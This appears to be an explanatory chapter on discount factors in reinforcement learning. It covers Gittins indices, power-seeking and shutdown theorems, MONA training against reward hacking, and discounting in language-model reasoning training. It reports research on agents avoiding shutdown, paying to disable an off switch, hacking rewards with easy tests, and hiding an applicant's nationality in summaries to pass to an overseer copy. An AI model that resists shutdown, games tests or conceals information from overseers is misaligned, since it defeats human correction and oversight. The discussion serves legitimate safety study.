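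At γ = 0, only the next pull counts, so the untried arm's index is 0.5. At γ = 0.75, the index is 0.6211, according to values from Gittins's 1979 paper reproduced in *Gittens Index* (2019). (The table lists an arm with a uniform prior under one win and one loss.) An agent with γ = 0 therefore keeps a known arm that succeeds 60% of the time, while an agent with γ = 0.75 tries the new one.

For more patient agents, the index can be bounded without computing it exactly. One simple rule is to pull the new arm until its first failure. The chance that the first t pulls all succeed is 1/(t + 1), so the ratio for this rule is (L − γ)/(γL), where L = −ln(1 − γ). The index is at least this high. For an upper bound, suppose the agent could learn the new arm's exact success rate from a single pull. It would then leave any known arm that yields less than (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ. A real agent learns more slowly,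 so its index can't be higher than this.

| γ | Untried arm's index is at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.612 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.677 | 0.760 |
| 0.99 | 0.793 | 0.909 |

If the known arm gives a reward 78% of the time, an agent with γ = 0.9 should keep pulling it, while an agent with γ = 0.99 should try the new arm. Both agents earn 0.28 points less on average on the first pull of the new arm, but the agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, rather than 10, in which to benefit if the new arm turns out to be better.

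*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) proves that, if rewards are normally distributed, an arm's Gittins index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's beliefs about the arm's average reward as γ approaches 1. The agent believes the true average has probability γ of falling below this quantile. A very patient agent therefore judges an uncertain arm by nearly the highest average reward it could plausibly have.

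The index also applies to investments in which the agent knows all the probabilities. In an example from Chakravorty and Mahajan, an arm gives 16 points in one state and 19 in another. A pull leads to a state that gives 30 points 80% of the time from the 16-point state, but only 10% of the time from the 19-point state. Given two copies of the arm, one in each state, an agent with γ = 0 pulls the 19-point copy. At γ = 0.75, the 16-point copy has an index of 21.25 and the 19-point copy has an index of 20.37, so the agent takes the lower reward first. The optimal choice switches where the two indices are equal, at γ = 15/37, or about 0.405.

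### Do patient agents seek power?

An agent can also give up immediate reward to have more options later. The value of those options depends on the agent's reward function, so a general claim about their value has to cover many reward functions.

Suppose an agent can either settle permanently in state A now or pass through a corridor state and then settle permanently in one of three other states. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Settling in A, with reward x, returns x/(1 − γ). Taking the corridor returns y + γm/(1 − γ), where y is the corridor's reward and m is the highest reward among the three states beyond it. The corridor is better if x is less than (1 − γ)y + γm. On average y is 1/2 and m is 3/4, and since x is uniform, the probability that the corridor is better is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. This probability rises from 50% for an agent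 that ignores future rewards (γ = 0) to 72.5% at γ = 0.9, and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the optimal value, R(s) is the reward of the state itself, and E averages over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the part of the future that the agent can influence, and the factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1.

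With independent uniform rewards, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. In this theory, the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward, unlike in a task that ends. A state from which the agent can stay forever either there or in a neighboring state has a power of 2/3. If the agent can visit the neighboring state but must return immediately, the power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent and falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because being unable to stay in the neighboring state matters only to an agent that values rewards beyond the next step.

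Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions. To define "most", they rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and require an action to be optimal in at least as many of these versions as the alternative. They prove that an action meets this requirement if the futures available after it include a relabeled copy of all the futures available after the alternative, and the agent can't reach those states by any other route. This holds at every γ from 0 to 1.

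The copy has to match step by step, which is a strict requirement. The corridor example doesn't meet it, because settling in A starts one step earlier than settling in any state beyond the hall. For less symmetrical environments, Turner and colleagues prove a theorem only for agents that maximize average reward per step, where delays along the way no longer count. Their best-known conclusion, that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown when they could settle in other states instead, comes from this limiting case, which they label γ = 1. They conjecture that optimal policies at γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

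So the theorems don't prove that raising γ always makes an agent seek more power. The results about keeping options open apply to impatient agents too, and the shutdown result applies to a limit that no agent with γ below 1 reaches. The theorems also concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and trained agents may not be optimal.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that these results support predictions about dangerous AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes three objections:

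- Avoiding shutdown is a much weaker claim than disempowering humanity, and having power in the technical sense is compatible with wanting to use it to help people.
- If a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there. Either the problem has an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to behavior.
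- An agent maximizes the reward function it has, and what most rearrangements of that function would favor doesn't directly tell us what the agent will do.

The last objection seems the most serious to me only if training picks rewards very differently from how a random rearrangement would, and there is good reason to think it does.

 

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, so some versions are likelier than others.

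A related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár depends more directly on γ. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes their setting, in which a trained agent meets a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose the agent has learned rewards that make shutting down optimal. If the shutdown state's reward is then swapped with that of a state the agent can keep returning to, shutting down is no longer optimal for high enough γ. The agent can collect the swapped reward repeatedly, and the delay in reaching it barely reduces its value.

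To turn this into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramár assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

### Paying to control a shutdown button

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step while it runs and nothing after shutdown. Someone will press its shutdown button before the next step unless the agent uses resources now to prevent it. By the investment rule, preventing the shutdown is worth giving up anything less than γ/(1 − γ) points. That threshold is 1 point at γ = 0.5, 9 points at γ = 0.9 and 99 points at γ = 0.99.

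Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general version that doesn't assume a constant γ. He describes each possible future by the agent's utility at each step and the time of any shutdown. An agent counts as patient in a given case if it has two preferences:

- it would give up e units of utility at an earlier step to gain ke units at a later one;
- it would turn down e extra units at the earlier step if they cost it le units at the later one.

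For an agent with a constant discount factor γ and two steps that are d apart, both preferences hold when k and l are greater than 1/γᵈ. A higher γ therefore allows smaller k and l.

According to the theorem, the agent will accept an early loss to influence the button in every such case. Either it would rather lose e early and keep running, with ke more later, than be shut down before the later step, or it would rather be shut down than gain e early and keep running with le less later. The more patient the agent is, the larger the early loss it will accept for a later gain of a given size.

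The proof compares shutdown with simply continuing to run. If the agent likes continuing at least as much as shutdown, it prefers the version with an early loss and a later gain to shutdown, because patience makes it like that version more than continuing. If it prefers shutdown to continuing, it also prefers shutdown to the version with an early gain and a later loss, which it likes less than continuing.

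This reasoning needs four assumptions besides patience. The agent's preference between two options can't depend on which other options are available. Its preferences must be transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. They must also be complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Finally, the agent must be indifferent between futures with the same utilities at each step and the same shutdown time.

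Thornley illustrates the result with an agent whose utility is the number of facts it discovers. He argues that a useful agent should at least prefer discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 facts at step 1. If this agent is also indifferent to adding an empty step before shutdown, it would give up 50 facts at step 1 to delay its shutdown and discover 101 facts at step 2. With a constant discount factor γ, the agent would make this trade if γ were only slightly above 50/101 (about 0.495). At γ = 0.99, it would give up as many as 99 facts at step 1 for the same 101 facts at step 2.

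Training agents to be impatient is one possible response, and Thornley considers it promising, but impatience also makes an agent less useful. It works only if interfering with the off switch always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. If an agent can disable its off switch while giving up almost nothing, only a γ very close to 0 would stop it.

Thorstad's main objections are to another of Thornley's theorems, which shows that agents will try to prevent a shutdown if they prefer the button to stay unpressed. He points out that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and that an agent that cares about what people want may also object to resisting them. If that evidence leads the agent to expect a loss of 1 point on every step it keeps running, a more patient agent, with a higher γ, will be willing to give up more points to be shut down.

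Thornley questions whether training can reliably produce an agent that cares in this way. An aversion to tampering with the button might cover only the methods that came up in training, or it might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain. A patient agent would also be willing to put more effort into finding a method that its training had missed.

Another way around the theorem is to give up complete preferences. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grids to have no preference between shorter and longer runs while still collecting coins efficiently within each run. Thorstad objects that these agents can forgo large rewards. If pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, the agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

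### Training an agent not to invest

Impatience can also help prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In some hacks, an early action sets up a larger reward later. An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to take that action unless it also brings an immediate reward.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a training method around this idea, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). It trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its current action, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. An overseer adds extra reward, the "approval", for actions that look useful for the future. The agent can therefore learn to act on a long-term plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

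The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards, so the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon.

In the first environment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the whole problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Easy tests raised only the reward for the second step, so MONA gave the model no incentive to write them.

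In the second, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it called a Welsh applicant's finances sound but said an otherwise identical English applicant's needed caution. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

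The third environment was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with a box, then push in both boxes and collect the 1-point reward twice, losing 0.01 points for each extra step. The researchers varied the horizon, the number of steps ahead for which rewards counted, instead of discounting rewards gradually. Hacking became more likely as the horizon grew. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough for the agent to complete the task as intended. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

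The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, and the agent learned to pass that copy hidden information about nationality. The immediate reward now depended on later events, so setting γ to 0 no longer kept the agent from optimizing for them. MONA also can't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected test answers.

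The loss in capability is harder to measure. On the loan task, MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality, which was below the score of the model that cheated. In general, an agent trained this way will earn less reward than one trained to maximize the whole return, and some of the lost reward may come from good strategies the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a mistake at the time, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it, so a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

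## When does discounting make an agent end an episode, and when prolong it?

Ending an episode is like an investment in reverse: the agent takes one payment now and gives up everything it would have received later. Suppose that on each step the agent can either stay, for a living reward r, or leave, for an exit payment T that ends the episode. Staying forever has a return of r/(1 − γ), so the agent should stay if

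r/(1 − γ) > T

With r = 1 and T = 10, staying and leaving are worth the same at γ = 0.9. An agent with γ = 0.8 values staying at 5, so it leaves, while an agent with γ = 0.95 values staying at 20, so it stays.

Now suppose each step gives a reward of r = −1 and leaving gives T = −10. The switching point is still γ = 0.9, but the agent now stays when γ is below it and leaves when γ is above it. At γ = 0.8, staying is worth −5, which is better than the −10 for leaving. At γ = 0.95, staying is worth −20, so the agent leaves.

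Raising γ gives more weight to rewards from later steps but leaves the immediate exit reward unchanged. It therefore favors prolonging the episode when those later rewards are positive and ending it sooner when they are negative.

If r and T have opposite signs, γ doesn't affect the optimal choice, because r/(1 − γ) has the same sign as r at every γ below 1. An agent that gains 1 point per step and would lose 10 by leaving should always stay, and one that loses 1 point per step and would gain 10 by leaving should always leave. If r and T have the same sign and r is smaller in size than T, the optimal choice switches at γ = 1 − r/T.

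The agent could also stay for n steps and then leave. That plan has a return of

(1 − γⁿ) · r/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · T

This is a weighted average of the values of staying forever and leaving now, so no finite delay can beat both. A delay of any length beats leaving now exactly when staying forever does, which is why the threshold doesn't depend on n. With r = 1 and T = 10, leaving now is worth 10. Staying for one step and then leaving is worth 9 at γ = 0.8 and 10.5 at γ = 0.95, and staying for ten steps is worth about 5.5 and 14. If T is exactly r/(1 − γ), every leaving time is equally good.

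### Putting off a penalty

Suppose each step of waiting gives no reward (r = 0) and the only way to end the episode is to take an action with a reward of −100. Ending the episode after n steps then has a return of −100γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, the return is −100 for ending now, about −37 after 100 steps and about −0.004 after 1,000 steps. Waiting longer always gives a higher return, so the agent never ends the episode. The same is true at γ = 0.5 and at γ = 0.9999. All finite delays have the same return only when γ = 1.

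If there is a deadline, the agent takes the penalty on the last permitted step. If the rules require it to take the penalty eventually but set no deadline, no optimal policy exists, because taking it later is always better.

If the agent loses a small number of points for each step it waits, its best choice again depends on γ. With a loss of 1 point per step and a penalty of 100, the agent takes the penalty at once if γ is above 0.99 and otherwise never takes it. At γ = 0.98, it values the endless losses at −50 and so prefers them to the penalty, although their undiscounted total reaches 100 after 100 steps and keeps growing. The choice also depends on γ if waiting loses no points but the penalty grows by 5% per step. Postponing the penalty is then worthwhile only when γ is below 1/1.05, or about 0.952, the same threshold as for the fish stock that grows by 5% a year.

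In a two-state lecture example by Mansour (1999), the agent can't avoid the bad outcome but can delay it. The second state costs 1 point per step forever and has no exit. In the first state, the agent has two options:

- take 10 points and move to the second state for certain;
- take 5 points and have an even chance of remaining in the first state, where it can choose again.

The second state has a value of −1/(1 − γ), so taking the 10 points is worth 10 − γ/(1 − γ). If the agent always takes the 5 points instead, the value V of the first state satisfies

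V = 5 + (γ/2)V − (γ/2)/(1 − γ)

Solving this for V gives the third column below.

| γ | Take 10 points | Keep taking 5 points | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 | 10 points |
| 10/11 | 0 | 0 | both |
| 0.95 | −9 | −8.57 | 5 points |

The value γ = 10/11 comes from comparing the 5 points the agent gives up now with what it can expect to gain one step later. If it remains in the first state for one more step, it can take the 10 points then instead of losing 1 point, a gain of 11 points. Everything after that is the same as if it had taken the 10 points at the start. The agent remains half the time, so the expected discounted gain is 5.5γ, which equals 5 when γ = 10/11.

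Taking the 5 points keeps the agent out of the bad state for only two steps on average, counting the current one. For a very patient agent, the bad state has a very large negative value, but even that agent gains less than 1 point from this choice because it will incur most of the loss whatever it does.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. The ranking of policies stays the same. In an episode of N steps, the constant adds

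c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant to every reward changes the return by an amount that grows in size with the episode length N, so a positive constant favors long episodes and a negative one favors short episodes. If all policies produce episodes of the same length, the constant doesn't affect how they rank.

The agent that loses 1 point per step (r = −1) and 10 points for leaving (T = −10) leaves at γ = 0.95. If we add 2 to every reward, so that r = 1 and T = −8, it stays forever at any γ. In the pleasant version (r = 1, T = 10), subtracting 2 from every reward gives r = −1 and T = 8, and the agent leaves at once at any γ.

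Adding a constant to every reward can also change the choice between two episodes that both end. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can get 5 points on the first step and stop, or 6 points on the fifth step and stop. The short episode is worth 5 and the long one 3.94. With 1 extra point on every step, they are worth 6 and 8.03. The long episode is better whenever the constant is above about 0.34.

This happens because an agent receives exactly 0 after an episode ends, so it matters whether the ordinary rewards are above or below 0. A designer could instead model the terminal state as one the agent never leaves and add the constant c to the reward there too. The task would then never end, and the constant would not change which behavior is optimal.

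Adding a constant c to the reward at every step favors longer episodes much more when γ is high. At γ = 0.5, a 100-step episode gains about 0.002c more from the constant than a 10-step episode does. At γ = 0.99, the difference is about 54c. A slight positive bias in the rewards can therefore make an agent with a high γ prolong an episode, even if it would have a negligible effect at a low γ.

### Agents that circle for praise

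People who train an agent by hand seem to have such a bias. Around 2012, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* examined how it affects agents with different discount factors. In their experiments, a person watched an agent and pressed one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1. The agent learned to predict these rewards and chose actions to maximize the discounted sum of its predictions. Knox and Stone wanted to know which γ produced the best performance on the task the person was trying to teach.

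In earlier data from two tasks, trainers had given more positive reward than negative in 45 of 46 training sessions, and equal amounts in the other. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines per game gave mostly positive reward.

If the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, this habit creates what Knox and Stone call the positive circuits problem. The environment probably contains a loop that earns more praise than blame. At γ = 1, repeating the loop forever has an infinite return, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can match it. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 points per step is worth 50, and a trainer who gives 1 point per key press may still be unable to offer that much for finishing.

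The first experiment used the "mountain car" task, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone took reward models learned from 19 trainers, held them fixed and trained agents on each with 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. At γ = 1, agents trained on any of the 19 models never reached the goal in the final 500 episodes. At γ = 0.99, the same was true for 18 of the 19 models. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were going in circles.

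One weakness of this design is that the 19 people had originally trained agents with γ = 0, and they might have given different rewards to a patient agent once they saw how it behaved. In the second experiment, 42 people recruited online therefore trained an agent that already had the γ being tested. The agent moved through a grid of 30 cells in which the shortest path to the goal took 19 moves. A session ended after the agent reached the goal five times or took 300 steps.

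Success fell steadily as γ rose through 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Significantly more agents reached the goal all five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The evidence for a difference between 0 and 0.9 was weaker (p = 0.03), and the difference between 0 and 0.7 wasn't statistically significant. With only 7 to 10 people per group, the experiment couldn't have detected a small effect.

Trainers adapted somewhat, but often not enough. One person in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work, and successful trainers of patient agents gave a lower ratio of reward to punishment. Still, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with positive net reward, including half of the models from people who had punished more than they rewarded.

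Knox and Stone conclude that low values of γ, such as 0, work best for human reward in episodic tasks with a goal. The drawback is that the reward must then specify what to do in each state. A patient agent that had learned the goal could find a new route if the old one were blocked, or a better route than the trainer knew. Their argument applies only to tasks that end. This fits the rule about constants, because adding the same amount of praise at every step of an endless task wouldn't change the ranking of policies.

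A similar problem, survival bias, can arise without any human pressing keys. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. One common reward is −ln(1 − D), which is always positive. Suppose an agent can imitate the expert well (D = 0.5) and finish in 20 steps, or wander forever while imitating the expert poorly (D = 0.2). It earns 0.693 points per step in the first case and 0.223 in the second. At γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 6.1 and wandering 2.2. At γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 12.6 and wandering 22.3. The poor imitation becomes optimal when γ rises above about 0.981.

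Another common reward, ln D, is always negative and has the opposite bias, so an agent trained on it can learn to end the episode early. Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues, who studied both biases, proposed also learning a reward for the terminal state and counting it as if the agent stayed there, so that the state's value is no longer fixed at 0.

### Discounting a correct answer

When researchers use reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason, each token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes is an action, and the reward typically comes only at the end. If a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected return at γ = 1 is the probability of a correct answer, however long the response. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1 and describes a lower γ as a largely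 unexplored way to control length.

If a reasoning model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no reward or penalty for the tokens before it, then with γ below 1, a correct answer after n tokens is worth γⁿ. A model that already knows the answer should therefore give it at once. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggested early on that reasoning models might need discounting, since some wrote very long responses even to simple sums. It also proposed pairing different prompts with different values of γ, such as "Work as quickly as possible" with a low γ.

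But a model may need the extra tokens to get the answer right. Suppose one policy is correct 90% of the time after 400 tokens and another is correct 88% of the time after 200. Their returns are 0.9γ⁴⁰⁰ and 0.88γ²⁰⁰, which are equal at γ ≈ 0.99989. The more accurate policy is better at γ = 0.9999, but the shorter one is much better at γ = 0.999, a value that would count as very patient in most of the examples so far.

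Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed this trade-off and tested it. If a policy is correct with probability p and its correct responses have an average length of L tokens, then for γ close to 1 its return is approximately

p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks and differences in accuracy p dominate. Ayoub and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has a threshold below 1 for γ. When γ is between that threshold and 1, every optimal policy has the highest accuracy in the set and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses.

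The theorem doesn't quantify how much shorter those responses will be. Ayoub and colleagues also derive a bound on how close to 1 γ has to be, but its exponent includes the number of states, which is astronomical for a language model. In practice, they recommend lowering γ until training accuracy starts to fall.

They trained the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They discounted the reward for a correct answer but not the reward for correct formatting, and they based the discount only on the number of tokens in the reasoning part of the response. When they discounted over the whole response instead, accuracy on a set of grade-school problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped trailing zeros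 from long numbers. They also penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, since a model that shortens its responses too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

The table gives results for two models, each tested on the grade-school problems (GSM8K) and on harder competition-style problems (MATH).

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
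|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

Responses became 13% to 22% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues also trained two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, and tested them on four other sets of mathematics problems. Phi-4's responses became 33% to 43% shorter and Qwen's 14% to 22% shorter. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points on any test. It rose by about 10 points on AMC 2023, but that test has only 40 problems, so the gain is about four problems.

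The accuracies matched closely partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose which results to report. For each model and dataset, they picked the version with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted model's. The results therefore show that a suitable γ existed in these cases, but a γ picked without such a search might do worse. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K, responses kept getting shorter as γ fell, and accuracy eventually fell too.

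Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a separate discount factor for each kind of reward. With a lower γ on the reward for correctness, the model switched between approaches more often, quickly abandoning any that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer, and its performance got worse. They suggest that only the last tokens before the answer received much credit, so the model undervalued useful intermediate steps. For a penalty on repeating text, a low γ worked better because it concentrated the penalty on the tokens that were actually repetitive.

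### Why wrong answers get longer

Reasoning models often write longer responses as training goes on, even at γ = 1. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trace part of this growth to negative rewards for wrong answers and to a parameter called λ, which is easy to confuse with γ.

The study examined PPO (proximal policy optimization), a training algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected return after each token. Each token produces an error signal, which is the difference between the return the network estimated before the token and its estimate afterward, including any reward received. PPO calculates a token's credit, which determines how much to reinforce it, by adding up the error signals from that token onward, multiplying the signal l tokens later by (γλ)ˡ. Both parameters reduce the influence of later events, but γ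 also defines the return that the model should maximize, while λ affects only how PPO estimates credit. If the second network's estimates were perfect, changing λ wouldn't change the average credit, but changing γ still would.

With γ = 1, λ below 1 and a single reward at the end of N tokens, Fatemi and colleagues show that the average training loss is approximately

−R / (N(1 − λ))

where R is the final error signal, which has the same sign as the reward. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the final signal reaches back only about 20 tokens with much force, and PPO then averages over the whole response. If R = −0.5, the loss is about 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Training tries to lower the loss, so a wrong answer does less damage in a long response. If R is positive, the loss is lowest for short responses.

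This argument compares the loss at different lengths, so it doesn't strictly prove that each training update makes wrong responses longer. An experiment by Fatemi and colleagues gives that claim some support. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems it never solved, so it always received a reward of −0.5. As training continued, the loss fell and the responses got longer. On problems the model could sometimes solve, its responses got shorter as accuracy improved.

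They then used this result to shorten responses without changing γ. They gave two reasoning models a second round of training on just eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. Across four tests, average response length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one, while average accuracy rose slightly. Both models scored 2 to 3 points lower on MATH problems but much higher on science questions.

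A γ below 1 would add a second reason to prolong wrong responses, and this one comes from the goal itself. If a wrong answer earns a reward of −0.5, the model can shrink the discounted penalty by postponing it. At γ = 0.999, the return is about −0.18 after 1,000 tokens and −0.003 after 5,000. A model that expects to be wrong should therefore keep writing for as long as it can. Ayoub and colleagues avoided this incentive by giving wrong answers a reward of 0.

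The relative size of the two rewards also matters. If a correct answer earns a and a wrong one earns −b, answering has a positive expected value only if the model's chance of being right is above b/(a + b). With a = 1, this threshold is 1/3 for b = 0.5 and 2/3 for b = 2. Below the threshold, answering has a negative expected value, and the model does better to keep going. Yeo and colleagues found that responses got longer as the reward for a correct answer fell relative to the reward for a wrong one, and they interpret this as learned risk aversion.

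Penalizing each token also shortens responses. Ayoub and colleagues argue that a small enough penalty produces the same priorities as discounting, with accuracy first and length second. With a larger penalty, the two methods can favor opposite choices. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem if it writes 500 more tokens, and giving up is worth 0. At γ = 0.999, trying is worth 0.3 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.18, so the model should try. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, trying is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it should give up immediately. Discounting can't make giving up better than trying if the reward is never negative.

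Fatemi and colleagues likewise warn that per-token penalties can teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem. They recommend using λ rather than discounting to encourage brevity, because with discounting, a correct answer beyond the model's effective horizon has too little influence on its early tokens.

### Discounting each turn of a longer task

For models that act over several turns, researchers can apply γ once per turn instead of once per token. *GEM* (2025) describes agents trained to guess a number between 1 and 50, learning after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. With γ = 0.9, the agent discovered binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess and needs at most six. With γ = 0.999, the agent in the example shown used all ten of its guesses and repeated one.

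This difference probably comes from the strength of the learning signal. The optimal policy can't explain it, because a quick solution is better than a slow one at both values of γ. Finishing in six turns instead of ten raises the return by about 52% at γ = 0.9, but by only 0.4% at γ = 0.999, which is easily lost in training noise.

More recent work on harder tasks found that discounting per turn can considerably reduce how many tasks a model completes. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of three sizes to complete everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as changing one alarm and turning off others. After each turn, the training program checked how many of the task's requirements the model had met, and it rewarded progress as well as final success. From smallest to largest, the models completed 71.5%, 78.2% and 78.7% of the test tasks with γ = 1 per turn, but 68.5%, 68.2%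 and 65.1% with γ = 0.95.

Ma and colleagues describe the cause as a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, inserting a turn that changes nothing lowers the credit of every earlier turn by 5% of the discounted value of the rewards that follow it. The tax is the same whether the extra turn was wasted or a useful check. When all the sampled attempts at a task succeeded, the shortest one received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1 lowered this share to between 5% and 16%.

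For the middle-sized model, which has 9 billion parameters, the results by difficulty were:

| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The discounted model used fewer turns on every kind of task and lost the most accuracy on medium and hard ones. For the smallest model, turns fell by similar amounts on easy and medium tasks, but success fell by at most 5 points. In another version, Ma and colleagues applied the discount only when every sampled attempt had succeeded, so it affected only how successes ranked against each other. This did not hurt the smallest model, but the other two still lost more than 4 points.

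The method adds two kinds of credit and discounts only one, so these results don't directly measure what is optimal at γ = 0.95. It compares whole attempts by their undiscounted scores, while the discounted credit for individual turns favors speed.

The results are also compatible with the success of Ayoub and colleagues, who lowered γ only as far as training accuracy allowed. Ma and colleagues compared γ = 1 with only one lower value, 0.95 per turn. That is a heavy discount for tasks of this length, since a reward 30 turns away keeps only 21% of its weight.

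## How many times can the optimal policy change as the discount factor rises?

Most of the examples so far have one or two switching points, and the Berkeley grid with a noise of 0.01 has three. An MDP can have any number of switching points, but the number is finite if the MDP has finitely many states and actions.

### Why there are finitely many

Take a policy that never randomizes and always chooses the same action in a given state. Its return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. In the three-state exercise, for example, always going right returns 2γ/(1 − γ²) from Home. The general reason lies in the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which has no maximum in it:

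V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

Here r(s) is the expected reward for the policy's action in state s, and P(s′ | s) is the probability that this action leads to s′. With n states, there are n linear equations in n unknowns. Cramer's rule expresses each unknown as one determinant divided by another. A determinant is a sum of products of coefficients, and each coefficient here is constant or linear in γ, so both determinants are polynomials in γ.

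The difference between two policies' returns is also a ratio of polynomials. It is zero only where its numerator is zero, and a polynomial can't have more roots than its degree unless it is zero everywhere. So from any given state, two policies either have the same return at every γ or tie at only finitely many values of γ. A finite MDP has finitely many pairs of policies, and the set of optimal policies can change only where two policies tie.

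In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), Grand-Clément and Petrik bound the number of ties. For an MDP with n states, the numerator has degree at most 2n − 1, and one of its roots is always γ = 1. For each starting state, two policies can therefore tie at no more than 2n − 2 discount factors below 1.

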